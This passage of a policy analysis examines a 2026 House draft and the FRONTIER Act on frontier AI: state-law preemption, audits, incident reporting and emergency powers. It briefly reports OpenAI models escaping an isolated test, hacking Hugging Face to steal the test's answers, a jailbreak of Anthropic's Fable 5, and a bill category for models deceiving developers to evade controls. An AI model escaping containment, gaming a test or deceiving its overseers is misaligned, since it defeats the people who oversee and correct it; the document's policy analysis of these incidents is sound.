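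The same reasoning applies to the Commerce Department's power to set a minimum quality for companies' safety documents. New York's law gives some rulemaking power to the state's financial regulator, but Bullock doubts that it could supervise California software companies as closely as a federal department could. Bullock may underestimate the regulator, which already supervises some of the world's largest banks. Still, it would have to write rules for an industry based mostly in another state, and companies could challenge its authority to do so.

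All of this assumes that the Commerce Department would do the job well. Bullock concedes that Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, has generally signaled skepticism about AI safety and has not publicly changed his mind since Mythos. Bullock thinks the law would still be worth having because a more willing administration could use it later.

The draft's expiry date weakens that reply. If Congress had passed the draft at the end of 2026, about two of its three years would have fallen within President Trump's term. If the department had neglected the rules until January 2029, the next administration would have had less than a year to write them, license auditors and see any results, while the bar on state laws would have applied throughout.

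### The export controls on Fable 5

Bullock argues that Congress should act soon, mainly citing the export controls that led Anthropic to withdraw its Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models. The June 12 order, issued eight days after the draft's release, required government approval before any foreign national could use either model. FGS Global's *AI Policy Newsletter* (2026) reports that the government cited a jailbreak, a way of getting around a model's safeguards, that worked on Fable 5. Anthropic disputed how serious the jailbreak was and said that applying the same standard to the whole industry "would essentially halt all new model deployments."

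Legion LegalTech, a legal technology firm, sued the government, according to Lau and colleagues. By June 26, Anthropic and the administration were discussing a shared technical method for judging future jailbreaks. The Commerce Department lifted the controls at the end of the month but said it "reserves the right to reevaluate."

Bullock takes no position on whether the decision was wise. He objects that the government seems to have been caught by surprise, relied on powers Congress had not designed for AI, and gave the company no due process. He calls the result a de facto licensing regime. He expects that, without a statute, officials will handle the next dangerous model in the same improvised way and the intelligence agencies will play a growing part.

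Under the draft, Anthropic would have had to publish its risk assessments for Fable 5 by the release date. The jailbreak might have counted as a failure of the model's risk-mitigation measures, in which case Anthropic would have had to report it to CAISI within 15 days. Officials would therefore have known more about the model and had specialists to consult.

But the draft did not say how serious a jailbreak must be before the government may restrict a model, and it gave companies no procedure for contesting such a decision. Had the draft been law, the administration could probably still have issued the same order on the same day. The episode is a strong argument for a federal law on dangerous models, but the draft dealt mostly with information.

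An incident the following month showed the same limit. During a test with safeguards removed, OpenAI models found unknown security flaws, broke out of an isolated computer and hacked Hugging Face to steal the test's answers. The draft would have treated this as a loss of control, so OpenAI would have had to send CAISI a confidential report, but it could have kept using the models in the meantime. OpenAI's public account of the incident went beyond what the draft would have required.

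### Gaps in the draft's federal rules

Bullock calls the lack of effective whistleblower protection "a serious defect." The draft would have protected workers who reported violations of federal law, but state laws already protect many of them, including in California, where most of the relevant employees live. The new protection would have mattered more to workers in states with weaker laws.

Bullock worries more about dangers that break no law. Suppose an engineer finds that a model can help an amateur make a pathogen, and the company releases the model anyway after publishing every document the law requires. The company may have broken no law, so it could fire the engineer for reporting the danger to the government. Senator Chuck Grassley's bill would protect that engineer.

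California's SB 53 already gives similar protection to employees of frontier developers if their work includes managing the risk of critical safety incidents. The draft would probably have left that protection in place, since a ban on retaliation regulates how a company treats its staff, but SB 53 would not have helped an engineer in Texas.

The draft's other major gap was the lack of a clear duty to fix what auditors found. CAISI might have tried to create one by rule, but Bullock thinks courts could well have rejected it, because in recent years they have been skeptical of agencies that read their powers broadly. In 2024 the Supreme Court told judges to stop deferring to agencies' interpretations of unclear statutes. A sentence in the law itself requiring fixes would be much safer. Trahan's office told critics it might be willing to fix both problems, and Bullock said fixing them would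 significantly improve his view of the bill.

A less obvious flaw was that the draft did not say what should happen if a court struck down one part of it. Courts normally presume that the rest of a statute survives. The duty to publish safety documents was open to a First Amendment challenge because it compels companies to speak, and xAI is already making that argument against California's training-data law. If a company won such a case against the federal rules, states could have remained barred from regulating AI development, with much less federal regulation in place of their laws. If a court instead struck down the preemption, companies could have kept their federal duties and lost their protection from state ones. Congress could have prevented both outcomes with a clause that voided the preemption if the duties were struck down, and vice versa.

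The draft also did little to ensure that the model a company tested was the one it sold. A release report did not have to include a digital fingerprint of the model's weights, so the required records would not have shown whether a company had tested one version and released another. The government would have had to discover a switch some other way and then prove that the company had knowingly made a false statement.

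The draft would have let developers publish a model's weights and its risk report on the same day, and nobody can recall weights once other people have copied them. Federal merger law deals with a similar problem by making companies notify the government of a large deal and usually wait 30 days before completing it. A waiting period for open-weight models would have given CAISI time to read the report before release, but it would also have moved the draft closer to requiring government approval, which its sponsors had avoided.

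### Two ways to read "specifically regulating"

Analysts also disagreed about how many state laws the draft would have overridden. Its preemption clause covered laws "specifically regulating the development" of an AI model. According to Bullock, no existing preemption law uses the phrase "specifically regulating," so no court has had to interpret it in this setting. The phrase is narrower than "relating to," which other federal statutes use and which can cover any state law connected to the subject. It is probably broader than "expressly regulates," which appears in the CAN-SPAM Act, the federal law on commercial email.

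If a court looked only at a state law's wording, the draft would override laws that explicitly regulate the development of models, but not those that regulate only their sale or use. If the court looked at the law's effect instead, the draft would override any state law that in practice controls how companies develop models, whatever its wording.

Bullock expects courts to look at a law's effect, mainly because of *National Meat Association v. Harris*, the 2012 case about pigs that could not walk. California argued that its ban on selling their meat regulated a market, not slaughterhouses. The Supreme Court unanimously rejected this argument. It said the ban "functions as a command to slaughterhouses" and that accepting the argument would let any state regulate slaughterhouses by rewriting its rules as bans on sales. Courts have reasoned similarly about federal laws on air pollution, appliances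 and trucking, although Bullock admits that the clauses in all these cases were broader than the draft's.

Bullock discusses how the choice of reading would affect three state laws. California's would fare the same under both, but the outcomes for the Texas and Idaho laws would depend on the reading.

| State law | If courts look at wording | If courts look at effect |
|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | The main safety duties fall | The main safety duties fall |
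| Texas TRAIGA | The bans on developing certain AI systems probably fall | Those bans fall, and related bans on distribution are at risk |
| Idaho Conversational AI Safety Act | Survives | Uncertain |

California's SB 53 is the easiest of the three laws to assess. Its central duty is for developers to explain, in safety frameworks, how they decide whether a model is safe enough to release. The draft counted that decision as part of development, so it would have preempted the duty either way. Smaller requirements might have survived, such as reporting incidents that involve models already on the market.

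Illinois's law would have fared much the same. The draft covered existing and future laws alike, so it would have applied even though Governor Pritzker signed the law a month after the draft came out. Illinois could have argued that its annual audits also check how companies manage models after release, and a court might have let that part stand. But the audits depend on a safety framework that largely concerns decisions made before release, and Trahan's office listed the law among those the draft would affect. The section that lets companies follow an equivalent federal law instead of the Illinois one would not have helped, because it only sets out when Illinois will accept federal compliance.

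The Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act (TRAIGA) is a harder case. Among other things, it forbids developing an AI system intended to produce child sexual abuse material or illegal deepfakes, or one that impersonates a child while describing sexual conduct. Because these bans cover development, they look vulnerable even under the narrower reading. Texas's one remaining textual argument would be that its law regulates AI "systems," while the draft protected the development of "models," and a company can build a system around a model it did not train. That argument would support applying the bans to a company that only wrote an app, but not to one that fine-tuned a model to produce the images.

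The Texas law also forbids distributing such systems. If courts looked only at wording, that ban would survive and preserve most of the practical protection, because a system that nobody may distribute can do less harm. But Texas would lose the power to act before a developer released a system.

The choice of reading matters for laws such as Idaho's, one of several state child safety laws that regulate the "operators" of chatbots and do not mention training. Bullock argues that companies could realistically comply with some of these laws only by training or fine-tuning their models differently. The draft counted both as development, so he says it is unclear whether courts would let such laws stand.

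The answer probably depends on the duty. An operator can meet a requirement to tell users that they are talking to a machine by putting a notice on the screen. A requirement that a chatbot never encourage a child to self-harm is harder to meet, because the operator may have to change how the model responds. But many operators rent their models from another company and cannot retrain them. They would have to use filters, restrict who can use the product or choose another supplier, none of which seems to count as developing a model.

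Bullock predicts more broadly that the draft would override any law that companies can realistically satisfy only by changing how they develop models. The meat case does not quite support this. California's sales ban depended on what had happened inside the slaughterhouse, and meat from a pig that could not walk might look exactly like any other meat, whereas a chatbot law like Idaho's depends on what the product does to the person using it. A state law against selling any model whose developer had not tested it for biological weapons risks before release would be closer to the meat ban. A court would very likely have struck down such a law, even though its text covered only sales.

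The draft also expressly protected state laws on what happens after deployment. If every law that led companies to retrain their models counted as regulating development, that protection would cover very little. Courts usually avoid readings that make part of a statute pointless, so they would probably have settled on a test between the two, which would have left most chatbot laws in force but led to years of lawsuits about the exceptions.

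Bullock also lists laws that he thinks the draft would "almost certainly" have overridden, including California's training-data law, some of California's privacy rules on automated decisions, and Colorado's SB 189, which replaced the state's earlier law on discrimination by automated systems. He is clearly right about the training-data law, which Trahan's office named too, but he seems too confident about the others. The draft might have overridden the parts that tell developers how to build their systems, but it left the regulation of deployment to the states, which would cover rules on how a bank or an employer uses automated decisions.

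### Why Bullock thought the draft would do net harm

The clause covered the development of "any artificial intelligence model," but a few commentators argued that it would override only the three frontier safety laws and later laws like them. That reading is hard to reconcile with the wording, and Bullock asked the sponsors to amend the clause if they meant it to be that narrow. He would have accepted a narrow clause, under which states would have given up their rules on catastrophic risk and received stronger federal rules on the same subject. He thinks most of the AI safety community would then have supported the draft or stayed neutral, along with some other opponents such as child safety advocates.

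He was most concerned about the laws that states had not yet written. He argues that California, New York and Illinois meant their laws as a foundation, and that the dangers of AI models will be harder to deny as the models become more capable. States would then probably pass laws in 2027, 2028 and 2029 that had no chance in 2026, and the draft would have blocked those that regulated development. The pace of state legislation so far supports his argument. Three states enacted frontier safety laws in just over nine months, while Congress had enacted none.

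He also thought the bargain made little political sense. Laws to protect children from AI have powerful supporters, and the draft put some of those laws at risk without offering any similar rules in return. People who cared mainly about child safety would have had no reason to accept it, however good its audits were.

Finally, Bullock worried that passing the draft could lock in the rules of 2026 "indefinitely." That looks overstated given the draft's three-year expiry date, although Congress might well have renewed the whole package without improving it.

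He was also willing to accept a compromise that would have blocked future state laws on catastrophic risk, even though he expects such laws to become more necessary as models improve. He can defend that compromise only by trusting federal regulators to tighten their rules in time. Even the narrower bargain therefore depended on the Commerce Department using its new powers, and he had already expressed doubts about Lutnick.

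Bullock opposed the draft as written but criticized people who rejected it out of hand. When the House Commission on AI and the Innovation Economy said the draft did not meet "the enormity of the moment," he asked which bill did. With a few exceptions, such as Grassley's whistleblower bill, he found the other federal proposals inoffensive and weak, consisting largely of meetings to plan voluntary programs. He wanted critics to help repair the draft or introduce a serious alternative.

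The critics' refusal of the June bargain looks more defensible now than it did in July, because other serious proposals have followed. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), published in Transformer, counted three serious frontier AI bills in early December, none of which would override stronger state laws, and called this "a remarkable shift in what's politically acceptable." Congress still has not passed any of the three.

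### Forecasts in June and July

Early forecasts were mostly pessimistic. On the day the draft came out, Axios expected "a difficult path forward" for any bipartisan AI bill that could pass both chambers. The observers ArentFox Schiff cited were even more pessimistic, partly because leading House Democrats opposed the draft.

PYMNTS's *Bipartisan AI Bill Is Getting Preempted by Bipartisan Resistance* cites a July 6 analysis by another law firm, Covington & Burling, which found that a month later the draft still faced opposition from Democrats who thought it restricted the states too much and from many Republicans and people in the industry who thought it restricted the states too little.

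Jung argued in late June that preemption would need a bipartisan compromise and that even a compromise might not be enough. The draft illustrates his point, since Obernolte and Trahan had found terms that one Republican and one Democrat could accept, but a law would need a majority in the House and 60 votes in the Senate. Bullock thought the draft might not pass soon for a similar reason. He described its sponsors as two relatively junior members who apparently lacked the support of their parties' leaders, and joked that it was a true compromise because "everyone hates it." Majority Leader Steve Scalise said he would look to the Energy and Commerce Committee for AI legislation, which left the matter to Brett Guthrie, who was working on his own plan.

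The draft included some provisions Republicans wanted. Zweifel-Keegan describes its study of "jawboning," the informal pressure that federal agencies put on AI companies over content, as a major conservative priority that also appeared in the White House framework. But the draft did not address copyright, although the White House had suggested that Congress consider licensing systems through which copyright holders could negotiate with AI companies. The omission avoided a fight with either the AI companies or the entertainment industry, but it also gave the administration one less reason to prefer the draft to its own framework.

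One section gave the sponsors some leverage. The 2015 law that protects companies when they share information about cyber threats was due to expire on September 30, and both industry and the administration wanted a long extension. The draft would have extended it to 2035. Such a deadline can help other provisions pass, but only if leaders refuse to pass the popular extension separately, and Congress had already extended the 2015 law for short periods in spending bills.

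Obernolte had also given his colleagues an easier way to support CAISI. The House Science Committee unanimously approved his H.R. 9363, which would write the center into law for five years with a budget of $20 million a year. Under that bill, CAISI would have no regulatory power, and companies would share information with it voluntarily. The bill overrode no state laws and went to only one committee, so it avoided both the dispute over preemption and Guthrie's committee. It also conflicted with the draft, because both would have rewritten the same section of an earlier AI law. If both had passed unchanged, CAISI's voluntary program could have been set to run two years longer than its power to regulate.

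## The FRONTIER Act of July 2026

On July 23, 2026, seven weeks after the draft's release, Obernolte introduced its rules for frontier models as a separate bill, H.R. 9925. The bill's full name is the Frontier Risk Oversight, National Transparency, Independent Evaluation, and Reporting (FRONTIER) Act. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) lists as sponsors the same six members who released the draft: Obernolte, Trahan, Franklin, Houchin, Peters and Subramanyam.

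The label "Obernolte–Franklin bill" is misleading. It comes from Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026), whose headline named only two of the three Republicans. The article lists Trahan as an original cosponsor, meaning she signed on when Obernolte introduced the bill.

The bill is 74 pages long, compared with 269 for the draft. Obernolte and Trahan left out the workforce title, with its layoff notices, and the research title. They also dropped the higher penalties for AI fraud, the study of federal pressure on AI companies over speech, and the entire cybersecurity title. Parshall (2026), in *Congress Moves at Tech Pace*, guesses that the sponsors had included much of this to trade away in negotiations. The sponsors kept the rules for frontier models but changed nearly all of them.

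| | June draft | FRONTIER Act |
|---|---|---|
| Release reports and incident reports | Frontier developers with more than $50 million in revenue in the previous year | All frontier developers |
| Published safety framework | More than $500 million in revenue in the previous year | More than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI development spending over 36 months |
| Assessment by a licensed auditor | Same companies, every six months | More than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in spending over 36 months; at least every six months |
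| Public access to audit findings | None required | A summary and a redacted report within 30 days |
| Usual deadline for incident reports | 15 days | 72 hours |
| Regulator | CAISI, with $100 million a year authorized | A new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, with no money authorized |
| Power to stop a model | None | Emergency orders by the Secretary of Commerce |
| Whistleblower protection | For reports of AI-related violations of federal law | None |
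| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation per day | The same, but $10 million per day for breaking an emergency order |
| State laws overridden | Those "specifically regulating the development" of any AI model | Those on catastrophic-risk disclosure, outside audits and incident reporting |
| Duration | Three years | No end date |

### Which companies the bill covers

Parshall, who runs the Canary Institute for AI Policy, calls the draft's exemption for developers with little revenue the "Ilya loophole," after Ilya Sutskever, whose company Safe Superintelligence reached a $32 billion valuation with about 320 words on its website. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) closes the loophole for the basic duties by requiring any company that starts training a model with more than 10^26 operations to report incidents and to publish a report when it releases the model.

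The heavier duties depend on spending as well as revenue, and the bill counts both over three years so that one unusual year matters less. Spending includes the cost of training, fine-tuning, securing and evaluating models, no matter how the company records it. Parshall thinks roughly five companies would be in the top group.

A company has to meet both tests to face the strictest duties, which leaves a smaller version of the same loophole. In *The FRONTIER Act Is Congress’s Best*, a commentary from the Foundation for American Innovation, King points out that a research company could spend well over $10 billion before it earned anything and still escape those duties. He would apply them to any company that meets either test. The new thresholds also exempt some companies that do sell products. The draft would have required a developer with $1.5 billion in annual revenue to have a licensed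 auditor. Under the bill, the same developer's revenue of $4.5 billion over three years would be too low to put it in the top group, however much it spent.

King also objects that the Commerce Department could raise the 10^26 threshold but never lower it. If developers learn to build equally dangerous models with less computing power, those models would fall outside the law. The bill even directs the department to consider advances in efficiency when it sets the threshold, and such advances would usually be a reason to lower it.

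The sponsors also narrowed the definition of catastrophic risk. As in New York's law, the deaths or damage must now come from a single incident, so the combined harm from many smaller cyberattacks by the same model would no longer count.

### Audits and incident reports

The bill splits the draft's audit in two. Every large developer, defined as one that must publish a framework, must hire an outside auditor once a year to check whether it follows that framework. A very large developer must also retain an independent verification organization (IVO), licensed by the Commerce Department, to judge whether its framework and precautions are good enough. King compares the yearly audit to checking that a student's essay answers the question, and the IVO's work to judging the essay's arguments.

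The yearly audit closely resembles the one in the Illinois law and has the same weakness Bullock found there, because the bill gives the department no clear power to define a competent audit. A developer that needs only the yearly audit could therefore still look for a lenient auditor.

The rules for IVOs improve on the draft in several ways. Companies would have to publish a redacted copy of each assessment, and officials who think a company has redacted too much could ask the department to review the redactions. A company that ignored an IVO's urgent warning could owe a penalty, which the draft did not clearly provide for. The department would no longer have to revoke an IVO's license over an unsafe model if the IVO had found the problem and recommended an adequate fix that the company did not make.

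Bullock had asked for an express duty to carry out an IVO's recommendations, but the sponsors did not add one. The company must describe what it has done or intends to do, and the IVO gives an opinion on whether that is enough. If the IVO decides that a model poses an imminent catastrophic risk, it has 72 hours to refer the matter to the Secretary of Commerce. For lesser problems, a company could accept an unfavorable opinion and keep selling the model.

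The bill also sets no deadline for the Commerce Department to license an IVO. The draft gave companies a year to hire licensed auditors, even if the government had not licensed any. Under the bill, the year starts only when the department licenses the first IVO with room for a client. This is fairer to companies, but it would let a department that disliked the assessments delay them indefinitely.

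The bill's new 72-hour deadline for incident reports matches those in New York and Illinois, and the bill would count the theft of model weights as an incident even if nobody was hurt. It also adds a kind of incident that the draft lacked, in which a model deceives its developer to get around controls in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk. Deception during a test designed to provoke it would not count.

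In exchange, the sponsors removed the draft's broadest category of reportable incident, failures of a model's risk-mitigation measures. The jailbreak of Anthropic's Fable 5 in June might have counted as such a failure. Under the bill, Anthropic would probably not have had to report it unless it led to catastrophic harm or a loss of control. Companies would not have to report every prompt that gets past a safeguard, but the government might not learn of the kind of problem that led it to order restrictions in June.

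The bill keeps the draft's apparent mistake about the most urgent incidents, which developers might have to report only to law enforcement.

The bill would require large developers to send the department a summary of the risks from their internal use of models, normally every three months. The draft provided a channel for such reports but no schedule. Companies could still withhold trade secrets and security details from the public, but would have to give the department unredacted copies of their frameworks and release reports. The bill exempts IVO assessments from freedom of information requests, but incident reports would have to rely on existing exemptions.

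### The new regulator and its emergency powers

The Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would write the rules, license the IVOs and receive the incident reports. *The FRONTIER Act Barely Creates Its Implementing Office*, a post on the forum LessWrong, points out that the bill creates the position in a single line of its definitions section. The bill authorizes no budget or special hiring, and its only fees would cover the cost of registering large developers. The Secretary would choose the Under Secretary without the Senate vote required for the department's other under secretaries. The rules on frameworks, auditors and model changes would be due within 180 days of the bill becoming law, and finding an Under Secretary would take up part of that time.

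The bill does not mention CAISI. Obernolte may have left it out because his other bill, H.R. 9363, would write CAISI into law, but the Under Secretary would still have no budget if both passed. King sees some sense in the separation because he wants CAISI to develop good tests and other officials to do the licensing and enforcement. That could work if Congress funded both offices.

Parshall complains that the bill grants no investigative authority, whereas the federal board that investigates plane crashes can demand evidence. He is right that the Under Secretary could not issue subpoenas, but he overstates the problem for very large developers. After an incident, the Under Secretary could order a new assessment, and the company would have to hand over the unredacted report and supporting materials on request. Smaller developers would face no comparable inquiry.

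The most important addition is the Secretary's power to suspend or restrict a model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk." It covers training and internal use as well as release, and it works as follows:

1. The Secretary issues a provisional order, which lasts up to 45 days. The company gets notice and a chance to fix the problem first, unless the Secretary decides that the danger is too close.
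2. The company has 10 days to request a hearing. The Secretary must hold it and decide within 30 days of the request, and has to show that adequate evidence supports the order.
3. The Secretary can then make a written finding and issue a final order for 90 days. Each renewal needs a new finding.
4. The company can challenge the final order in the federal district court in Washington, D.C.

Anyone who willfully breaks an order could go to prison for up to 10 years.

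This would also be the only way any federal official, including the president, could restrict a frontier model on grounds of imminent catastrophic risk. Trahan had complained in June that the administration was deciding company by company who could use new models. Unlike the draft, the bill offers a remedy for that.

The bill offers a partial remedy, because courts could not review a provisional order until a final one followed, except on constitutional grounds. The Commerce Department lifted its controls on Anthropic after 18 days. Under the bill, an order of that length could begin and end without a judge considering the evidence. An administration could also avoid the procedure by citing a different reason, such as espionage, for restricting a model.

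The bill also defines the danger loosely. A catastrophic risk is a "foreseeable and material risk" of very large harm, and an imminent one is "a present or impending catastrophic risk." Under a literal reading, a model that carries a material risk today poses a "present" risk, even if any harm is years away. But the bill lets IVOs approve a model with some catastrophic risk if its benefits outweigh that risk, so a company could pass its assessment and still receive an order to shut the model down.

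### Which state laws the bill would override

Congressman Jay Obernolte's office says in its summary that the bill "matches preemption to the governance functions the Act occupies," meaning that states would lose only the powers the federal government took up. The bill bars states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers in three areas: disclosure about catastrophic risk, outside audits related to it, and incident reporting. It comes much closer to that match than the draft does, though it still overrides some state rules that would have no federal counterpart.

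The clause is much narrower than the one in the June draft, which Trahan's office said would override California's training-data law, AB 2013. The FRONTIER Act would override a state rule on disclosing how a company trained its model only if the disclosure relates to catastrophic risk. AB 2013 has a different purpose, so it would almost certainly survive. A company could argue that the law does relate to catastrophic risk because a summary of training data might reveal, for example, that a model had learned from virology papers, but the limit would mean very little if so remote a connection were enough.

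The main duties in California's SB 53, on safety frameworks, model reports and incident reports, fall within the three areas. The June draft might have left in place SB 53's rule on incidents involving models already on the market, but the new clause covers that rule too. SB 53's protection for employees who raise concerns would survive, because none of the three areas covers employment. This protection matters more now that the bill has none of its own.

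This assumes that the clause reaches existing laws, which the word "new" makes uncertain. "New" could refer to duties that states create after the bill becomes law, in which case California, New York and Illinois could keep enforcing theirs. King seems to read it that way, since he writes that the bill would override "new state laws." But Obernolte's summary lists all three states' existing laws as the clause's targets, and Parshall expects the clause to override them. A court could also take "new" to mean anything beyond the federal requirements, and let states enforce duties that repeat the federal ones.

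The sponsors' reading is probably right, because a clause that spared the only three laws of its kind would hardly create a single national standard. But a summary is not part of the law, and Congress could remove the doubt by changing one word. Under either reading, states would have little room for new laws of this kind. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* lists bills in Michigan and Massachusetts that share the core of SB 53, so Massachusetts, Trahan's own state, would probably be among the first to lose a pending proposal.

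The preemption is broader than the federal duties in three respects.

It protects every company that builds, trains or owns an AI model, of any size. Suppose a startup trains a small, specialized model to design proteins, and the model could also help someone design a toxin. The federal rules would not apply because training the model takes far fewer than 10^26 operations, and a state could not require the startup to publish its safety tests.

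The part on incident reporting is also poorly drafted. It covers "safety or security incidents involving an AI model," without saying that they must be catastrophic. That wording might cover a state rule requiring developers of medical AI to report harmful misdiagnoses. The heading refers to "frontier AI," and the next clause covers "other events" that bear on catastrophic harm, which suggests that the sponsors meant only incidents of that kind. A court would probably agree, but a company could still argue for the broader reading.

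The third mismatch is timing. If the bill became law on January 1, 2027, the bar on state laws would take effect that day. The channel for federal incident reports might not open until the end of June, and companies would have until January 2028 to publish frameworks and arrange their first yearly audits. The IVO assessments would begin after that. If the clause covers existing state laws, no state or federal framework requirement would be enforceable for up to a year. The draft had the same gap, but its preemption expired after three years. The bill would make both the preemption and the federal duties permanent, and the permanent duties would give a future administration time to write good rules.

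The bill also regulates some matters on which it would not expressly override state law. Suppose a state banned the release of any model able to help an amateur make a pathogen. The June draft would have blocked that law as a regulation of development. The FRONTIER Act would not expressly block it, because the ban is not a rule about disclosure, audits or incident reports, although a company could argue that it conflicted with the federal test of weighing benefits against risks. California might then be able to forbid a model but not ask for its test results. That would be a strange result, and Obernolte, who wanted one national standard, can hardly have intended it.

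The bill addresses the fear of lawsuits over child safety more convincingly. Its preemption section does not affect state laws specifically about protecting minors from harm by AI systems, such as content that promotes self-harm. This exception is not limited to companies that deploy AI, so a state could enforce a rule on chatbots and teenagers even if the developer had to retrain its model to comply. The comparable exception for consumer protection and civil rights laws is weaker because it does not protect rules that impose duties on developers over training or release. Those rules would still escape preemption if they fell outside the three areas.

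Like the draft, the bill does not tie the preemption to the federal duties, so the preemption could survive if a court struck down the duties. Parshall says one sentence would fix this, and the fix is more urgent now that the preemption no longer expires.

### The sponsors' case and the escape at OpenAI

Houchin argued for the bill by saying that "just this week" an advanced AI system had broken out of its developer's testing environment (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI*, 2026). She was referring to the OpenAI models that escaped from a hacking test and broke into Hugging Face.

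The incident was a good argument for a reporting law. According to Parshall, Hugging Face described the attack publicly five days before OpenAI did. He reads the bill as treating any such escape as a "loss of control," which OpenAI would have had to report within 72 hours of having good reason to believe it had happened. But the bill does not define that term, and Parshall wants Congress to write his reading into the text. The power to restrict internal use is also relevant, because OpenAI was testing the models when they escaped.

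Houchin said this kind of incident "shouldn't stay behind closed doors." The bill would have only partly met her concern, since the report would have gone to the government in confidence. The public would have had to wait for the Under Secretary's yearly report to Congress, which would combine incidents and leave out companies' names.

The bill's text is dated July 22, so the escape came too late to explain most of it. Peters, who had not promised in June to vote for the draft, said he had supported it "so we could develop a better bill," and that input from researchers, experts and civil society groups had produced one. Subramanyam, who had said nothing about the text in June, called the situation "a four-alarm fire" and the bill "not perfect" but a step in the right direction. He wanted something that could pass this Congress.

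Obernolte and Franklin stressed how few companies the bill would burden. Franklin said that tying coverage to spending on AI would let small companies build new technology "instead of navigating unnecessary federal red tape." Trahan said the bill would bring transparency and independent oversight to the largest developers in return for "a single, clear national standard." All three could defend the bill to their parties, but Trahan had given up the workforce provisions she had presented in June as a case for labor.

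### Who changed position

Bullock changed his position the most. He had judged that the June draft would do more harm than good, but he called the new bill "by far the best AI safety bill ever introduced, in any jurisdiction," according to *What They're Saying*, from Rep. Lori Trahan's office. He still saw flaws and thought passing it would be "a pretty heavy lift." The sponsors made only one of the three main changes he had wanted, narrowing the preemption, so that must have mattered most to him. They did not add a clear duty to fix what auditors find, and the bill is worse than the draft on whistleblowers.

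The consumer group Public Knowledge also changed its position. It had opposed the draft because the preemption clause would have kept states from passing even light rules on transparency and testing. After the sponsors narrowed the clause, the group's senior policy counsel, Nicholas Garcia, called the bill "the best proposal (so far)" on frontier AI, according to *ICYMI* from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan. This is the clearest evidence that the sponsors could win over an opponent by changing the preemption clause alone.

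Encode had helped collect petitions against Trahan before the June release. Its general counsel, Nathan Calvin, now called the bill "meaningfully better" but said important issues remained. The AI Verification & Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), which works on auditing AI, called the bill the strongest federal proposal to date but wanted state laws to stay in force until their federal replacements were ready.

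The bill also appealed to people who generally prefer lighter regulation. Samuel Hammond of the Foundation for American Innovation liked that it relied on competing private verifiers and left most of the industry alone. His colleague King traces the idea to a 2023 proposal by the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield and Anthropic's Jack Clark, in which governments would set the goals and licensed private regulators would compete to achieve them. King thinks companies will avoid an IVO with a reputation for slow or incompetent work. That is probably true, but they may also avoid one with a reputation for strictness. The licensing rules would have to be strong enough to prevent this.

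Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) kept its position but softened its tone. Its president, Brad Carson, said in *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* that the sponsors had addressed some of the critical concerns about the draft. He objected that preemption would start immediately, while the market for auditors "will take years to set up." He also warned that the preemption clause would never expire and that courts might apply it to laws that protect patients and consumers. The bill's text supports his complaints about timing and expiry, and its loose wording on incidents makes his concern about the courts plausible. ARI also criticized the lack of a protected route for whistleblowers. An employee could use the bill's confidential channel for incident reports from the public, but would have no federal protection under the bill if the company found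 out.

Carson's other objection was that companies would decide for themselves whether a dangerous model's benefits justified releasing it. For the largest developers, an IVO would also make that judgment, but the company could release the model without the IVO's approval. A few days later, ARI's *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance* argued that no existing law or proposal required a developer's safety practices to be adequate. That fairly describes the FRONTIER Act, under which an IVO assesses whether the practices are adequate but the company has no express duty to make them so. ARI added that all three leading developers had weakened or worked around their own safety commitments over the past two years, which is a good reason not to rely on companies' own frameworks.

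Several of the draft's loudest critics do not seem to have said publicly whether the new bill satisfied them. In June, Public Citizen's *Obernolte-Trahan Bill Strips States Authority to Protect Consumers, Workers, and Children* had called the draft "a disastrous proposal," and the Tech Oversight Project had accused its sponsors of "maximalist preemption." The charge of maximalist preemption would be hard to make against the new bill, whose preemption clause covers three subjects and has an exception for children. The unions had less reason to support the new bill. It would leave AB 2013 in place for members of the Writers Guild, but it no longer offered workers anything.

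Trahan's office called the people it quoted a "broad coalition," and they range from AI safety campaigners to a think tank that favors light regulation. But most work on AI policy professionally, and the list includes no union, state official or AI company. Trahan would surely have quoted a large developer if one had been willing to praise the bill, so the companies that stood to gain a single national standard were apparently not yet ready to support the bill publicly.

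## From referral to the end of the 119th Congress

Obernolte introduced the FRONTIER Act on July 23, and the Speaker referred it that day to Energy and Commerce and, for the parts within its jurisdiction, to the Science Committee. *Congress Moves at Tech Pace* noted that seven weeks from draft to bill was fast for Congress, but neither committee appears to have held a hearing or a markup on the bill.

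On August 24, Kelley (2026) reported in *Lawmaker pushes for AI containment language in FRONTIER Act* that Suhas Subramanyam, one of the bill's sponsors, wanted a markup in September. He also wanted to add language on containing AI systems because OpenAI models had escaped from a test and broken into Hugging Face. The bill as introduced set no specific rules for keeping a model isolated during a test.

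As of September 9, the committees had taken no action on the FRONTIER Act, and it still had only its six original sponsors, according to the U.S. House of Representatives. The law firm Steptoe's *Federal Artificial Intelligence Legislative Tracker* (2026), updated on August 3, pairs more than 20 House bills on AI with Senate versions but lists none for the FRONTIER Act, and no senator seems to have introduced one since. A companion bill isn't required, but it lets Senate committees start work before the House has finished, which could have saved the sponsors time with five months left in the Congress.

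Brett Guthrie, who chaired Energy and Commerce, had little reason to hurry, since he was pursuing preemption separately. The sponsors had also given up some leverage in July, when they cut the cybersecurity title, which contained a popular extension of the law on sharing cyber threat information.

A bipartisan bill still had a chance after the election. On December 1 the House gave final approval to a compromise that eases permits for pipelines and other energy projects, and Guthrie praised it as "not perfect" but bipartisan, according to the House Energy and Commerce Committee's *House Passes Permitting Reforms to Lower Costs and Unleash American Energy* (2026). But the Senate had already passed its version of that bill, and the chairman wanted it, neither of which was true of the FRONTIER Act.

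### What the Science Committee approved instead

The ten AI bills that the Science Committee approved in June included several of the draft's less controversial ideas. The table shows the six bills that most resemble parts of the draft, with votes from the House Science Committee Republicans.

| Bill | Vote | What it would do | Similar part of the June draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Security and Innovation Act (H.R. 9363) | 29–0 | Write CAISI into law without regulatory power | CAISI's legal status, but not its power to license auditors or write rules |
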